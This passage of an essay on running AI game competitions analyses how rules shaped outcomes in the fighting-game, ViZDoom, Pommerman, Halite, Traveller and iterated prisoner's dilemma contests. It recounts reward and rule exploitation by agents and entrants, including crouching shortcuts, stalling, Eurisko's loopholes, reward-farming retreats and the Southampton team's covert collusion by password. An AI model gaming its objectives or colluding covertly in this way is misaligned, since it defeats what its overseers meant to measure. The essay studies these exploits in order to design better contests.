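Nobody has published a comparison of the same agents with known and hidden data, so the effect of hiding the data is unclear. The best evidence comes from *Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning* (2020). Its agent plans ahead with an evolutionary search and learns during the match what its opponent is likely to do. It beat all the 2018 entries with all three characters, and came second in 2019 with much less built-in knowledge of the game than the winner. The other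 four agents in the 2019 top five used Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations.

These results fit the idea that hidden data favour agents that plan over agents that follow fixed rules. But the organisers had also changed the ranking rules in 2016 to encourage AI techniques, and published a sample agent that used tree search, either of which could also have caused the shift away from purely rule-based agents. The 2019 winner also shows that built-in knowledge still helped when only one character's data were hidden. In 2020, with two hidden, the winner was ERHEA_PI, which, judging by its name, was probably a newer version of the planning agent that had come second.

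Hiding the data made the results harder to check. The software replays a match using the data on the viewer's own computer, and the lab never revealed the real data for GARNET and LUD. According to its 2020 results page, replays with those characters won't match the official scores and may look strange. An outsider who suspected a shortcut in one of these matches could not have examined it properly. The organisers could have avoided this by publishing the data after the final and using new data the following year, though this would have taken some extra work.

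The change was at least fair to entrants, because the lab announced in advance what would vary. The Doom organisers faced a much harder case in 2018, when they accidentally varied something.

### The starting room in the 2018 Doom contest

In the single-player track of the 2018 Visual Doom AI Competition, agents had to finish randomly generated levels as fast as possible. Each level had a five-minute limit, and an agent that failed to finish was given a time of five minutes. The organisers chose the best four of 204 agents from 51 teams and ran them on ten new maps. DoomNet led the first results with a total of 33.10 minutes. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University and Tencent, timed out on every map.

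The organisers changed the ranking a day later. Wydmuch (2018) explains in *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* that two separate things had gone wrong.

The organisers had run the wrong program, an agent that TSAIL had written for the multiplayer track. When they ran the right one on the same maps, it got very good times on three and timed out on the other seven.

TSAIL's agent timed out because it couldn't leave the starting room. On many maps, the agent began in a small room with doors. TSAIL had hardcoded the exit on the assumption that the agent always started directly in front of the doors, as a player does when alone in the game. But the organisers' grading program joined each game as a second player to record it, which moved the agent's starting position slightly to the right and caused the script to fail.

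Wydmuch looked at recordings and found that most of the other submissions also failed to leave the room, or got out only by luck after a long time. The organisers removed the doors and front wall of the starting room on six of the ten maps and reran all four agents. The table gives times in minutes, from the map-by-map results that Poznan University of Technology published.

| Team | Total, first results | Total, rerun | Rerun, six altered maps | Rerun, four unaltered maps |
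|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 50.00 (wrong agent) | 25.34 | 19.50 | 5.86 |
| DoomNet | 33.10 | 29.86 | 21.92 | 7.95 |
| VIPLAB | 40.02 | 31.54 | 24.87 | 6.67 |
| DoomGai | 50.00 | 37.33 | 25.65 | 11.68 |

TSAIL moved from joint last to first. Correcting the mix-up would not have made it the winner if the doors had stayed, since seven timeouts add up to 35 minutes, more than DoomNet's total. Wydmuch says the right agent would have come second on the original maps.

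Wydmuch was pleased that every agent's total had improved significantly, but the doors account for only part of the improvement. Together, DoomNet, VIPLAB and DoomGai improved by 24.4 minutes, 16.1 of them on the four maps the organisers had not altered. DoomGai had timed out on all ten maps at first, but in the rerun it finished two of the unaltered ones, in 1.00 and 0.68 minutes. Either the agents vary a lot from one run to the next, or something else about the evaluation had changed. Either way, a single run on ten maps is an unreliable basis for a ranking.

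### Was the re-evaluation fair?

The organisers clearly had to run the right agent. Their decision to alter the maps is harder to judge, because it helped a script that had failed when conditions changed.

Wydmuch justifies this on the grounds that the track was mainly meant to test navigation and exploration. If an agent never leaves the first room, the organisers can't measure how well it explores the rest of the level. The shift in starting position was also an accident of the grading software, and an entrant who practised alone would have seen the agent start in the centre. In the rerun, TSAIL had the lowest total on both the altered and the unaltered maps, which suggests that it navigated well but that the first results had not shown this.

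The other teams could object on several grounds. AIcrowd had told entrants that levels might contain doors "that need to be opened with the USE key", so getting through one was part of the published task. An agent that found the door by looking at the screen would have coped with starting a little to one side, and a contest in visual play ought to reward that ability. TSAIL also had some warning, because the grading program was also present in the public evaluation, where TSAIL's script had worked only some of the time. The organisers also altered the maps after seeing the results and talking to the team that stood to gain.

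TSAIL didn't break the AIcrowd rules for the track by hardcoding the exit, although those rules allowed the organisers to disqualify agents that were evidently unintelligent. The re-evaluation therefore requires the organisers to override a condition under which every team had competed.

The rerun was a reasonable test of which agent navigated best, but a poor way to decide the prizes. First place was worth $500 and second place $300. The organisers could have rerun all four agents on the original maps to award the prizes, and published the results without doors as a separate comparison. DoomNet would probably have stayed first. Combining the rerun times on the unaltered maps with the earlier times on the other six, and counting those six as timeouts for TSAIL, gives DoomNet 31.4 minutes, VIPLAB 34.0 and TSAIL 35.9. This estimate is rough because the times changed so much between runs, but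 it shows how much the result depended on the doors.

An organiser can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which conditions will vary and telling the entrants. If the organisers had written "Your agent may start anywhere in the room", TSAIL would have known that a fixed exit was risky. Rehearsal rounds on the final set-up would also have helped.

### Scripts that survive variation

Varying the conditions makes scripts harder to write, because the programmer has to handle more cases, but it can't stop a script that handles them all. The handwritten agents that won the NetHack Challenge checked the state of the game before each decision, and a rule such as "if the door is to the left, step left" would have got TSAIL out of any starting position. Once a programmer has written enough rules of this kind, the agent has much of the ability the organisers wanted to see, though not through learning.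 An organiser who wants to compare learning methods still needs a rule against scripts or a separate track for them.

An entrant can also collect several narrow scripts and let a small learning procedure choose among them. Sato and colleagues did this with three rule-based agents from the fighting-game contest. At regular intervals, their program picks the script i with the highest value of

X(i) + B √(ξ log(min(t, τ)) / N(i)).

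Here X(i) is script i's average result over the last τ intervals, measured as damage dealt minus damage taken, and N(i) is how often the program used it in that time. t is the number of intervals so far, and B and ξ are constants that control how readily the program experiments. The second term is large for scripts the program hasn't tried recently, so it keeps checking whether one of them has become the better choice. The combined program beat each of its three scripts, and did slightly better than they had against an agent that learned during the match. It learned only which script to use, and the scripts themselves were written by hand.

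To make constant crouching fail by varying the test, the Doom organisers would have had to vary the opponents, for example by entering their own agent that could aim down. Track 2 had a free place for one in 2016. But this agent would have had to find Arnold and hit it often enough to matter, and building it would have taken far more work than disabling a key.

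## Making death costly: how a respawn delay changes what wins

Besides banning the crouch for 2017, the Doom organisers made agents wait ten seconds to respawn after dying. In 2016, agents had respawned immediately. Wydmuch and colleagues say the delay was meant to encourage survival instead of "reckless killing" and to limit the frags that strong agents took from weak ones.

Under the 2016 rules, an agent lost so little by being killed that it could keep trading its life for kills. Weak agents also respawned immediately, so opponents could target them again. AbyssII, which finished seventh on Track 1, died 542 times in 110 minutes, and opponents caused 443 of those deaths.

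A respawn delay limits how often an agent can die. If a match lasts T seconds and every death means D seconds of waiting, an agent can die at most about T/D times, or 60 times in a ten-minute match with a ten-second delay. Ivomi averaged 105 deaths per match in 2016. On Track 1 in 2017, the highest average was TBoy's 33, so the delay affected agents through the time they spent waiting, not by capping their deaths.

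### How waiting turns into lost frags

Suppose an agent scores f frags and dies h times per second that it is alive. If it is alive for A seconds of the match, it dies hA times and waits hAD seconds. The two periods add up to the whole match:

A + hAD = T, so A = T / (1 + hD).

Its score is then

frags = T f / (1 + hD).

With no delay, the denominator is 1 and only the scoring rate f matters. With a very long delay, the 1 hardly matters and the score approaches (T/D) × (f/h), which ranks agents by frags per death. Lengthening the delay gradually shifts the ranking from scoring rate to frags per death. On Track 1 in 2017, hD was about 0.87 for the average agent, so scoring rate and survival both counted.

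Each death takes away D seconds of scoring time, worth about fD frags. That is 0.64 frags for Marvin, the 2017 winner of Track 1, and 0.79 for the runner-up, Arnold2. An agent that avoids one death gains somewhat less, because it may die again in the time it saved. The net gain is fD / (1 + hD), or about 0.41 frags for both agents.

Trading a life for a kill was therefore still profitable in 2017, since the agent gained one frag and lost less than half of one. A longer delay would not necessarily have changed this. The loss, fD / (1 + hD), always stays below f/h, the agent's frags per death. For Arnold2 that ratio was 0.84, so at its rates no delay would have made the trade unprofitable. For Marvin it was 1.16, and the delay would have had to be almost two minutes.

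The formula also shows that a delay limits the frags available from weak agents, because the agents that die most often spend the most time waiting to respawn. If the ten-second rule had applied in 2016 and everyone had otherwise played the same, opponents would have killed AbyssII about 243 times instead of 443 (a fall of 45 per cent) and Arnold 74 times instead of 98 (25 per cent). The 2017 results can't confirm this, because the organisers also introduced a compulsory elimination round and no weak agent reached the Track 1 final.

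Wydmuch and colleagues published the counts but no estimates of this kind. The rates and predictions below are new calculations from their tables, based on the assumptions that an agent scores and dies at a constant rate while alive and that changing the delay doesn't change how many targets it can find.

Neither is quite true. An agent that has just returned has lost its armour, and a longer delay leaves fewer opponents on the map. In 2017, an average of only 4.8 of the nine agents on Track 1 were alive at any moment. If having fewer targets slows every agent by the same proportion, comparisons between agents still roughly hold, though the totals don't. The formula also ignores that entrants would have trained differently under a different rule.

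### Two winners who depended on ten seconds

In 2017, Track 1 had ten 10-minute matches, and all nine agents played in every match. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Frags | Kills | Suicides | Deaths | Minutes alive | Frags per minute alive | Deaths per minute alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 248 | 315 | 67 | 213 | 64.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Arnold2 | 245 | 314 | 69 | 291 | 51.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
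| Axon | 215 | 252 | 37 | 278 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| TBoy | 198 | 229 | 31 | 330 | 45.0 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| F1 | 164 | 179 | 15 | 290 | 51.7 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| YanShi | 158 | 246 | 88 | 273 | 54.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| DoomNet | 139 | 179 | 40 | 280 | 53.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Turmio | 132 | 209 | 77 | 280 | 53.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| AlphaDoom | 109 | 139 | 30 | 281 | 53.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Marvin won by three frags. Arnold2 scored faster while it was alive, but it died so often that it had 13 minutes less in which to score. Setting the two agents' scores equal gives the delay at which they would have tied. With M for Marvin and A for Arnold2,

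D = (f_A − f_M) / (f_M h_A − f_A h_M),

which comes to about 9.1 seconds. With a shorter delay Arnold2 would have won, and with a longer one Marvin would have. The next table gives the predicted frags of the top four for several delays. The ten-second column contains the real results.

| Agent | No delay | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 384 | 302 | 248 | 183 |
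| Arnold2 | 476 | 323 | 245 | 165 |
| Axon | 401 | 280 | 215 | 147 |
| TBoy | 440 | 273 | 198 | 128 |

Without a delay, Marvin would have come fourth. TBoy would have gained most, because it spent 55 of its 100 minutes waiting to return.

Track 2 was just as close. Arnold4 beat YanShi by 275 frags to 273. It scored 4.3 frags per minute alive to YanShi's 4.0, but died 220 times to YanShi's 186. The two would have tied with a delay of about 11.3 seconds. By this estimate, Chaplot and Lample's agents would have won both tracks with an eight-second delay and neither with a twelve-second one. The organisers don't explain why they chose ten seconds.

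The break-even delays are sensitive to small changes in score, and a three-frag margin over ten matches could easily be luck. With ten more frags for Marvin, the break-even delay on Track 1 would be 6.6 seconds, and with ten fewer it would be 12.5. It is safer to conclude that the delay removed an advantage of roughly 90 frags that Arnold2 would otherwise have had, so the rule plausibly decided the winner. *CIG 2017 Competition Results* (Wydmuch, 2017) announced prizes of $500 for first place and $300 for second.

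The delay also left the organisers with less play to judge. The average agent spent 47 per cent of each match waiting. The agents on Track 1 were alive for about 480 minutes in total, compared with 930 in 2016. The organisers could have predicted most of this, since the 2016 death rate of 4.6 per minute implies that agents would wait 44 per cent of the time. To give every agent ten minutes of play, they would have needed matches of about 19 minutes.

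### A delay without the ban

If the organisers had introduced the delay without banning crouching, Arnold's crouching shortcut would have become more valuable. F1 and Arnold each played eleven matches on Track 1 in 2016, according to Poznan University of Technology. F1 scored 5.1 frags per minute and died 3.8 times per minute. Arnold, which crouched, scored 3.8 frags per minute but died 2.0 times per minute.

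With a ten-second delay, the formula predicts 344 frags for F1 and 311 for Arnold. F1's lead shrinks from 146 frags in the real contest to 33, while Arnold's lead over third-placed Clyde grows from 20 to 89. With a delay of about 20 seconds, Arnold would pass F1.

A rough estimate of the crouch's value assumes that a standing Arnold would have been an easier target. If opponents had killed it as often as they killed F1, and it had scored at the same rate as before, its own score would have stayed at 413 with immediate return. With a ten-second delay, it would have scored about 236, which is about 75 frags fewer than the crouching Arnold would have scored with the same delay.

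Chaplot and Lample thought that crouching reduced Arnold's frags by slowing it down. Under the 2016 rules, standing up would have improved Arnold's own score if it had raised the scoring rate at all. With the respawn delay, the rate would have had to rise by about 32 per cent to make up for the extra deaths, so a developer who already knew about the crouch would have had much more reason to keep it.

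The effect of a respawn delay depends on how often agents die. On the roomier maps of Track 2, IntelAct died 83 times in two hours and the crouching Arnold died five times. Arnold would have needed a delay of about 54 seconds to catch up. Under the ten-second rule, IntelAct would have lost only about 26 of its 256 frags. Organisers therefore can't expect a delay from one contest to have the same effect on different maps.

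It is better to decide what a death should cost and work out the delay from the previous year's logs. If avoiding a death should be worth p frags, rearranging the earlier expression gives

D = p / (f − p h).

At F1's 2016 rates, a penalty of half a frag per death requires a delay of about 9.4 seconds, close to what the organisers chose. The formula has no valid answer if p is at least as large as the agent's frags per death, because waiting alone can't impose a penalty that large.

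### Did the agents play more safely?

The organisers hoped the respawn delay would make agents try harder to survive. Deaths on Track 1 fell from about 46 per agent per match to 28 in 2017, but agents can't die while they are waiting to respawn. Deaths per minute alive is a fairer measure, and it rose. The middle column leaves out Ivomi, whose 727 suicides made up almost half of the 2016 total.

| Track 1, per agent | 2016 | 2016 without Ivomi | 2017 |
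|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per match | 46.4 | 40.9 | 28.0 |
| Minutes alive per match | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Deaths per minute alive | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Killed by opponents, per minute alive | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Suicides per minute alive | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Agents may still have been more careful than before, because their opponents had become more dangerous. For example, F1, which played in both years, died 3.8 times per minute alive in 2016 and 5.6 times in 2017, although its suicides became slightly less frequent. Michał Kempka, one of the organisers, wrote in the results thread that he had to concentrate much more when playing against the agents than he had in 2016, and that most of them shot at him as soon as he came into view.

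The other agents seem to have improved slightly relative to F1, but this doesn't show that the field as a whole became more careful. In 2016 the others, excluding Ivomi, died a little more often than F1 per minute alive, and in 2017 a little less often. Almost all of the 2017 difference comes from Marvin. Without Marvin, the others died 5.5 times per minute, nearly the same as F1. Entrants could also train against F1, which may have made it easier to kill.

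The respawn delay's effect is even harder to judge in Track 2. Deaths per minute alive rose from 0.9 to 3.4, but the 2017 maps were much smaller and agents met far more often.

Suicides are the clearest disappointment. Wydmuch and colleagues write that agents committed a similar number on Track 1 in both years. The raw count fell from 1,476 to 454 (from 749 without Ivomi), but agents also spent much less time alive, and without Ivomi the rate per minute alive hardly changed. Agents had good reason to avoid suicide, which already lost them a frag in 2016 and also brought a ten-second respawn delay in 2017. The organisers blame poor aim and a poor understanding of the surroundings, which led agents to shoot at nearby walls. A larger penalty can't help an agent that doesn't recognise the wall. Agents could learn to do better, though, since F1 committed only 15 suicides in 2017, compared with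 Marvin's 67.

The delay may also have encouraged attacks, because killing a rival now took it out of play for ten seconds and left it less time to score. This gave two agents competing for first place a reason to fight each other, which worked against the incentive to avoid danger.

The best sign that staying alive helped is Marvin's habit of collecting health packs and armour. Marvin took the most hits of any agent but lost only 27 health points per hit on average, compared with between 64 and 80 for the others. Even Doom's strongest armour absorbs only half of each hit, which is too little to explain the gap, so more of Marvin's damage probably also came from the edges of explosions.

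This shows that the contest rewarded survival in 2017, but Marvin may not have learned to survive because of the delay. Its developer, Ben Bell, first trained it on recordings of human players, who collect armour under any rules. Collecting armour also requires a map with enough items. Marvin came fourth on Track 2, where items were scarcer, and Wydmuch and colleagues suggest that this scarcity may be the reason.

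Bell's next agent, Marv2in, won the 2018 multiplayer track with 342 frags to the runner-up's 246, according to AIcrowd. Agents were still ranked by kills minus suicides. The published results don't list deaths, so they can't show whether Marv2in also won by staying alive.

### Other ways to charge for a death

An organiser can instead penalise deaths in the score. ZDoom's "Lose frag if fragged" option subtracts a frag from a player who is killed. Players already lose a frag for suicide, so the score becomes kills minus all deaths. The table applies this rule to the leading Track 1 agents and also ranks them by frags per death. It includes an imaginary agent that hides for the whole contest and is never found.

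| Year | Agent | Frags | Frags if being killed costs one | Frags per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | F1 | 559 | 184 | 1.35 |
| 2016 | Arnold | 413 | 315 | 1.90 |
| 2016 | Clyde | 393 | −33 | 0.77 |
| 2016 | TUHO | 312 | −41 | 0.67 |
| 2017 | Marvin | 248 | 102 | 1.16 |
| 2017 | Arnold2 | 245 | 23 | 0.84 |
| 2017 | Axon | 215 | −26 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | TBoy | 198 | −101 | 0.60 |
| Either | Hidden agent | 0 | 0 | undefined |

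With the penalty, the 2016 result reverses and the crouching Arnold wins by 131 frags. The penalty would have rewarded the shortcut even more than a ten-second delay, under which F1 stays ahead.

If each death subtracted a frag, the hidden agent would have come third in both years. Every kill would add one frag to the killer and take one from the victim, so the agents' scores would add up to minus the number of suicides. The average agent couldn't finish above zero, and an agent that did nothing would beat most of the others. A respawn delay avoids this problem because it multiplies the score instead of subtracting from it, so an agent with no frags stays at zero however long the delay is.

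Subtracting frags for deaths opens another loophole in ViZDoom. The sample agent in the organisers' paper calls a function to return to the game after it dies. An agent could avoid losing any more frags by not calling it. Organisers who use this rule should switch on the ZDoom option that forces players to return after a few seconds.

Ranking by frags per death would also have put Arnold first in 2016. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Lample and Chaplot warn that the similar ratio of kills to deaths is open to "camper" behaviour, in which an agent waits in a safe place to avoid dying, so they also report the number of kills. The ratio is undefined for an agent with one kill and no deaths. An organiser who wants to use the ratio needs at least to set a minimum number of kills.

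*Respawn Settings*, a guide to the commercial shooter Halo: Reach, describes two other options, a limit on the number of lives per round and a suicide penalty that adds seconds to the wait after a player dies by their own hand. A limit on lives works much like a very long delay. If every agent uses all its lives, the ranking is by frags per death, and the map empties as the match goes on. A longer wait after suicides would have addressed the organisers' complaint about agents shooting at walls more precisely, because it leaves the penalty for losing a fight unchanged.

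Entrants can also penalise death in training, whatever the contest's rules are. Lample and Chaplot gave Arnold's fighting network negative rewards for suicides and for losing health. F1's developers made the penalty for a death equal to the reward for a kill, which was far more than a death hurt an agent's results in the 2016 contest. By the earlier estimate, the right penalty under the 2017 rules was about 0.4 of a kill. An entrant who sets it much higher will train an agent that is too cautious for the contest.

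Developers at Ubisoft saw how sensitive play is to this number when they trained agents for Roller Champions, a team sport on skates in which a team can score several points with one goal. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), they compare three penalties for conceding points:

- With the full penalty, the agents lost as much when opponents scored as they gained by scoring. They played defensively and never attempted goals worth several points.
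- With half the penalty, they often attempted such goals and also developed sophisticated defences.
- With no penalty, they learned to score these goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend.

Ubisoft's developers could watch the result and train again. A contest organiser gets one attempt per edition, and it affects every entrant.

### Hiding and stalling

A delay can also make agents too cautious, because an agent that hides well and occasionally shoots a passer-by may gain a lot from it. Suppose the hiding agent never dies and its opponent dies 5.2 times per minute alive, the 2017 average. With a ten-second delay, the hiding agent can match its opponent's score with 53 per cent of the opponent's scoring rate while alive. With 30 seconds it needs 28 per cent, and with a minute only 16 per cent. Raising the delay until reckless play is no longer worthwhile may therefore make hiding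 the best strategy.

In Pommerman, a contest based on the game Bomberman, four agents move around a grid and place bombs, and the last agent or team alive wins. A killed agent doesn't return during the match. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) report in *Pommerman* that agents can get stuck in a strategy of never using bombs, because this keeps them from blowing themselves up. They can then defeat opponents only if those opponents make mistakes.

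Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate why the bomb looks so unattractive at the start of training. A bomb explodes after ten steps. An agent that places one from a typical starting position and then moves at random has about a 40 per cent chance of dying in the explosion. If it needs eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents, its chance of surviving all of them is

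0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2 per cent. And it receives no reward until its opponents are dead. Many wins also come from opponents killing themselves, so a passive agent may be rewarded for doing nothing useful.

Gao and colleagues kept the penalty but added a hand-written filter that removed moves certain to end in death, which improved learning significantly. Without the filter, their agent hadn't learned to beat even motionless opponents after 5,000 training rounds of 80 games each. Its caution came from a lack of skill, so changing the scoring might not have fixed it. The same could be true of Doom agents that kill themselves with rockets.

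Cautious opponents can also be hard to beat. *Skynet* (2019) describes an agent trained with such a filter, which won about 70 per cent of its games against a team of the contest's standard agents but only about 10 per cent against a deliberately cautious team. Many of the remaining games were draws. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) reports that Skynet drew five of its eight matches with another learned agent, Navocado, in the 2018 contest.

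In later experiments with the top five teams under the same rules, the best three won 87.1 per cent of their matches against Navocado and Skynet and tied only 10.2 per cent. An organiser who sees many draws should therefore check whether the agents are choosing to stall or are too weak to win.

Resnick and colleagues planned to rerun any tied match. If the rerun also ended in a tie, they would keep replaying it until someone won, on a board that shrinks after a fixed number of steps. Shrinking the board removes hiding places without changing the penalty for dying, so cautious agents can play as they like until the tie-break. But agents in the tie-break play a slightly different game, because they have to cope with moving walls.

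In the first Halite contest, bots fought for territory on a grid, and those that survived longer ranked higher, according to Halite's *Game Rules*. In *History*, an entrant recalls that two bots began following a "non-aggression pact", avoiding attacks on neighbours that left them alone. Both did well, and by the last day nearly all of the top ten had adopted some version of the pact. Some bots then broke it in the final turns, and others started breaking it earlier to get ahead of them. This account is from memory, but the incentive is clear, because two bots that fight weaken each other and the others move up.

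Widespread caution can also let an aggressive entrant win. In the 2022 Neural MMO contest, agents competed to survive, fight and trade in a large shared world. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) reports that most entrants avoided fights to get the full ten points for survival. The entrant realikun fought more, grew stronger than the cautious agents, beat them when fighting became unavoidable later in the game, and won every track. If most agents are hiding, an organiser may not need to intervene as long as the rules still let a strong attacker win.

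A competition needs a rule against stalling when neither side has a reason to attack. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a training run that collapsed after about 1.6 million steps. A squad of agents and its scripted opponent both retreated, and the squad kept collecting, without fighting, small rewards meant to guide its tactics. The developers stopped instructing the squad to retreat when it faced opponents that might also retreat, but left the reward unchanged.

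The organisers of a contest can't give entrants' agents instructions of this kind. In its StarCraft tournament, AIST ends any game in which nothing has died for ten minutes and gives the win to the bot with the higher in-game score. The trailing bot then has to attack, while the leader can sit still. That seems fair, because the leader has done something to earn its position. But under the rule as written, a single death restarts the ten minutes, so a losing bot could keep the game going by sacrificing a worker every nine minutes. A fixed limit on game length, which the Doom contest already had, would prevent this.

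## Testing a rule change before and after the contest

A close reading of AIST's stalling rule is enough to find its gap, but other gaps show up only in play. A rule change meant to close one gap can also open more. In a 1982 war-game tournament, the organisers changed the rules that the previous year's winner had exploited, and the changes opened new gaps. In a 2004 tournament, the organisers relaxed a rule to encourage new ideas, and one team used the freedom to take the top three places.

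### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets fight in knockout rounds. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and the designs usually decided the battle. In 1981 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University won with a fleet he had designed using his program Eurisko. The program invented fleets, fought simulated battles between them, and turned the results into rules of thumb for the next designs. Lenat says in *EURISKO* that he checked its output about every 12 hours of running time and removed ideas he thought were bad. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40.

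The game's designers had already looked for the best fleet using linear programming, a method for finding the best mix when every effect is proportional to quantity. They settled on about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, it lost more ships than its opponent in each exchange of fire, but after four exchanges it had 46 left and the opponent had one.

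A linear model would probably miss rules whose effects change in jumps. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough people, 100.

Lenat describes other gaps, and the changes the organisers made in response, in the same paper and in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983).

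| What the 1981 rules allowed | What Eurisko did with it | Change for 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged ships could withdraw and repair themselves during a battle | A tiny boat, too agile to hit, could hold the front line while the other ships made repairs | No repairs |
| Fighters could carry their own launching equipment and throw it away | The fighters needed no carrier | Such designs became illegal |
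| Damaged ships could swap places at once with fuel ships in the rear | Warships doubled as fuel ships and took over at the front | Swapping took longer |

The boat won the 1981 final without fighting. Lenat told his opponent that whenever Eurisko was losing, he could leave the boat in front, repair everything else and start again. The opponent had nothing that could hit it, and surrendered. (Lenat's two papers differ on what happened to the boat in 1982. One says that the repair ban made it almost useless, the other that it became illegal.)

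Each change seems to have stopped the trick it targeted, but Lenat says together they created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. The organisers had also made large weapons much cheaper, but Eurisko's new fleet still had none. Most of its ships were now very fast and had no armour, and Eurisko won again.

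According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time in the first year. By 1982, however, Eurisko had general rules of thumb that still applied, such as choosing values near, but not at, an extreme. The short notice may therefore have hurt the other players more. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

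In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft from February 1982, Housman (1982) lists fifteen proposed changes and reports that players had tried them all in consolation rounds, with an "excellent reception". He identifies real faults in the rules: missiles weighed nothing, some battles ran for hundreds of turns without a result, and players bought single weapon batteries only to absorb damage. Eurisko's ships used a lone laser this way.

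But consolation rounds are normally for players who have been knocked out, and Eurisko never was. The trials probably showed how the changes worked with weaker fleets, designed by people who weren't searching for loopholes. Lenat had also probably seen the proposals five months before the tournament, since the surviving copy of the draft comes from a Stanford computer directory labelled with his initials.

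### The Southampton team

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the iterated version the same two players play many rounds, and a program's tournament score is its total points against every other program. The contest is meant to show which strategies do well against opponents they can't communicate with.

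Earlier tournaments had allowed one program per researcher. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, say that the organisers of the 2004 rerun explicitly invited multiple entries, to stimulate new research. Rogers and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, designed a team with one leader and several ordinary members:

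1. Every program in the team opens with a fixed sequence of moves, which works as a password.
2. If an ordinary member recognises the leader, it cooperates for the rest of the game while the leader defects.
3. If two ordinary members recognise each other, both cooperate.
4. If an ordinary member doesn't recognise its opponent, it defects for the rest of the game.

In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the opening lasts five to ten moves. In a 200-round game with a ten-move opening, the leader collects 5 × 190 = 950 points from a member over the remaining 190 rounds, while an outsider gets at most 190 from the same member. Each member therefore gives the leader an advantage of at least 760 points over every outside rival.

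A program playing at random would match a five-move password once in 32 games and a ten-move one once in 1,024, but a longer password leaves fewer rounds to exploit. Some leagues also had noise, which occasionally changed a player's move. If noise changes one move in ten, a ten-move password arrives intact only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Rogers and colleagues used error-correcting codes to let a program recognise a slightly garbled password.

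Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams, give the scores from the main 2004 league in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton's best three programs scored 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511. The best program from outside the team scored 100,611.

Sources disagree about the size of the team. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) gives 60, while Slany and Kienreich count 112 of the 223 entries but aren't sure that all of them colluded. The scores fit the lower number better. The best outside program, GRIM, cooperated until its opponent defected and then defected for the rest of the game. Against 112 members that always defected, it would have earned about 200 points per game, so it would have needed to average 705 in its other games to reach its actual score. Two programs that always cooperate earn only 600 each. With 60 such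 members, GRIM would have needed an average of 544, which is more believable.

Southampton's entries broke no rule, but their success is weak evidence of how to play against strangers. The leader won mainly because other programs gave it points, which was possible because entrants were invited to submit several programs.

### What a limit on entries would do

Without a limit on team size, the largest team has a huge advantage. Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 copies of one helper program, but the organisers accepted only one. The pair estimate that 100 more helpers would have put their leader 43 per cent ahead of Southampton's.

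The limit on entries per team has to be low, because Rogers and colleagues found that a team making up less than 15 per cent of the field, or about 33 programs out of 223, is typically enough to win. In 2005 the organisers added a league with one entry per team, which prevents open teamwork but not secret help. First and second place in that league were only 1.2 per cent apart. With 50 programs and 200-round games, that gap is smaller than the 760 points a single secret helper is worth.

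Secret helpers are hard to catch. Slany and Kienreich entered one group under the name of an invented person, apparently without the organisers noticing. They also nearly made a false accusation of collusion when two weak programs in the 2005 league kept cooperating while the winner defected. They then saw the two programs treat their own entry the same way. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

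An organiser therefore has to check who the entrants are as well as count their entries. AIST allows each StarCraft author two bots, one personal and one from a group project. A bot based on someone else's published code must differ from it by at least 15 per cent, and padding doesn't count towards that difference.

Changing the scoring might also help. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that such teams fail in an evolutionary tournament, where low-scoring programs leave fewer copies in the next generation. The helpers die out, leaving the leader no one to exploit. Rogers and colleagues report that their team still does well in this format when there is noise. This may be because its ordinary members also cooperate with each other, so they don't depend entirely on the leader. An organiser should test the new scoring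 against a real team before relying on it.

### Paying people to break the draft

The easiest test is to publish the draft rules and ask people to find flaws in them. Two of the reviewers whose comments appear in Housman's draft spotted potential problems without having to play a game. One noticed that a proposed rule would let players hide a huge warship between two small fighters. The other warned that a rule on weapon damage might cause disputes because of how it interacted with the way players resolved combat.

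A course at Northeastern University, in which teams of students entered robots in a competition, offered credit for finding exploits. The proposed scale was:

- 2 points for a robot that breaks a rule, with the set-up needed to reproduce it
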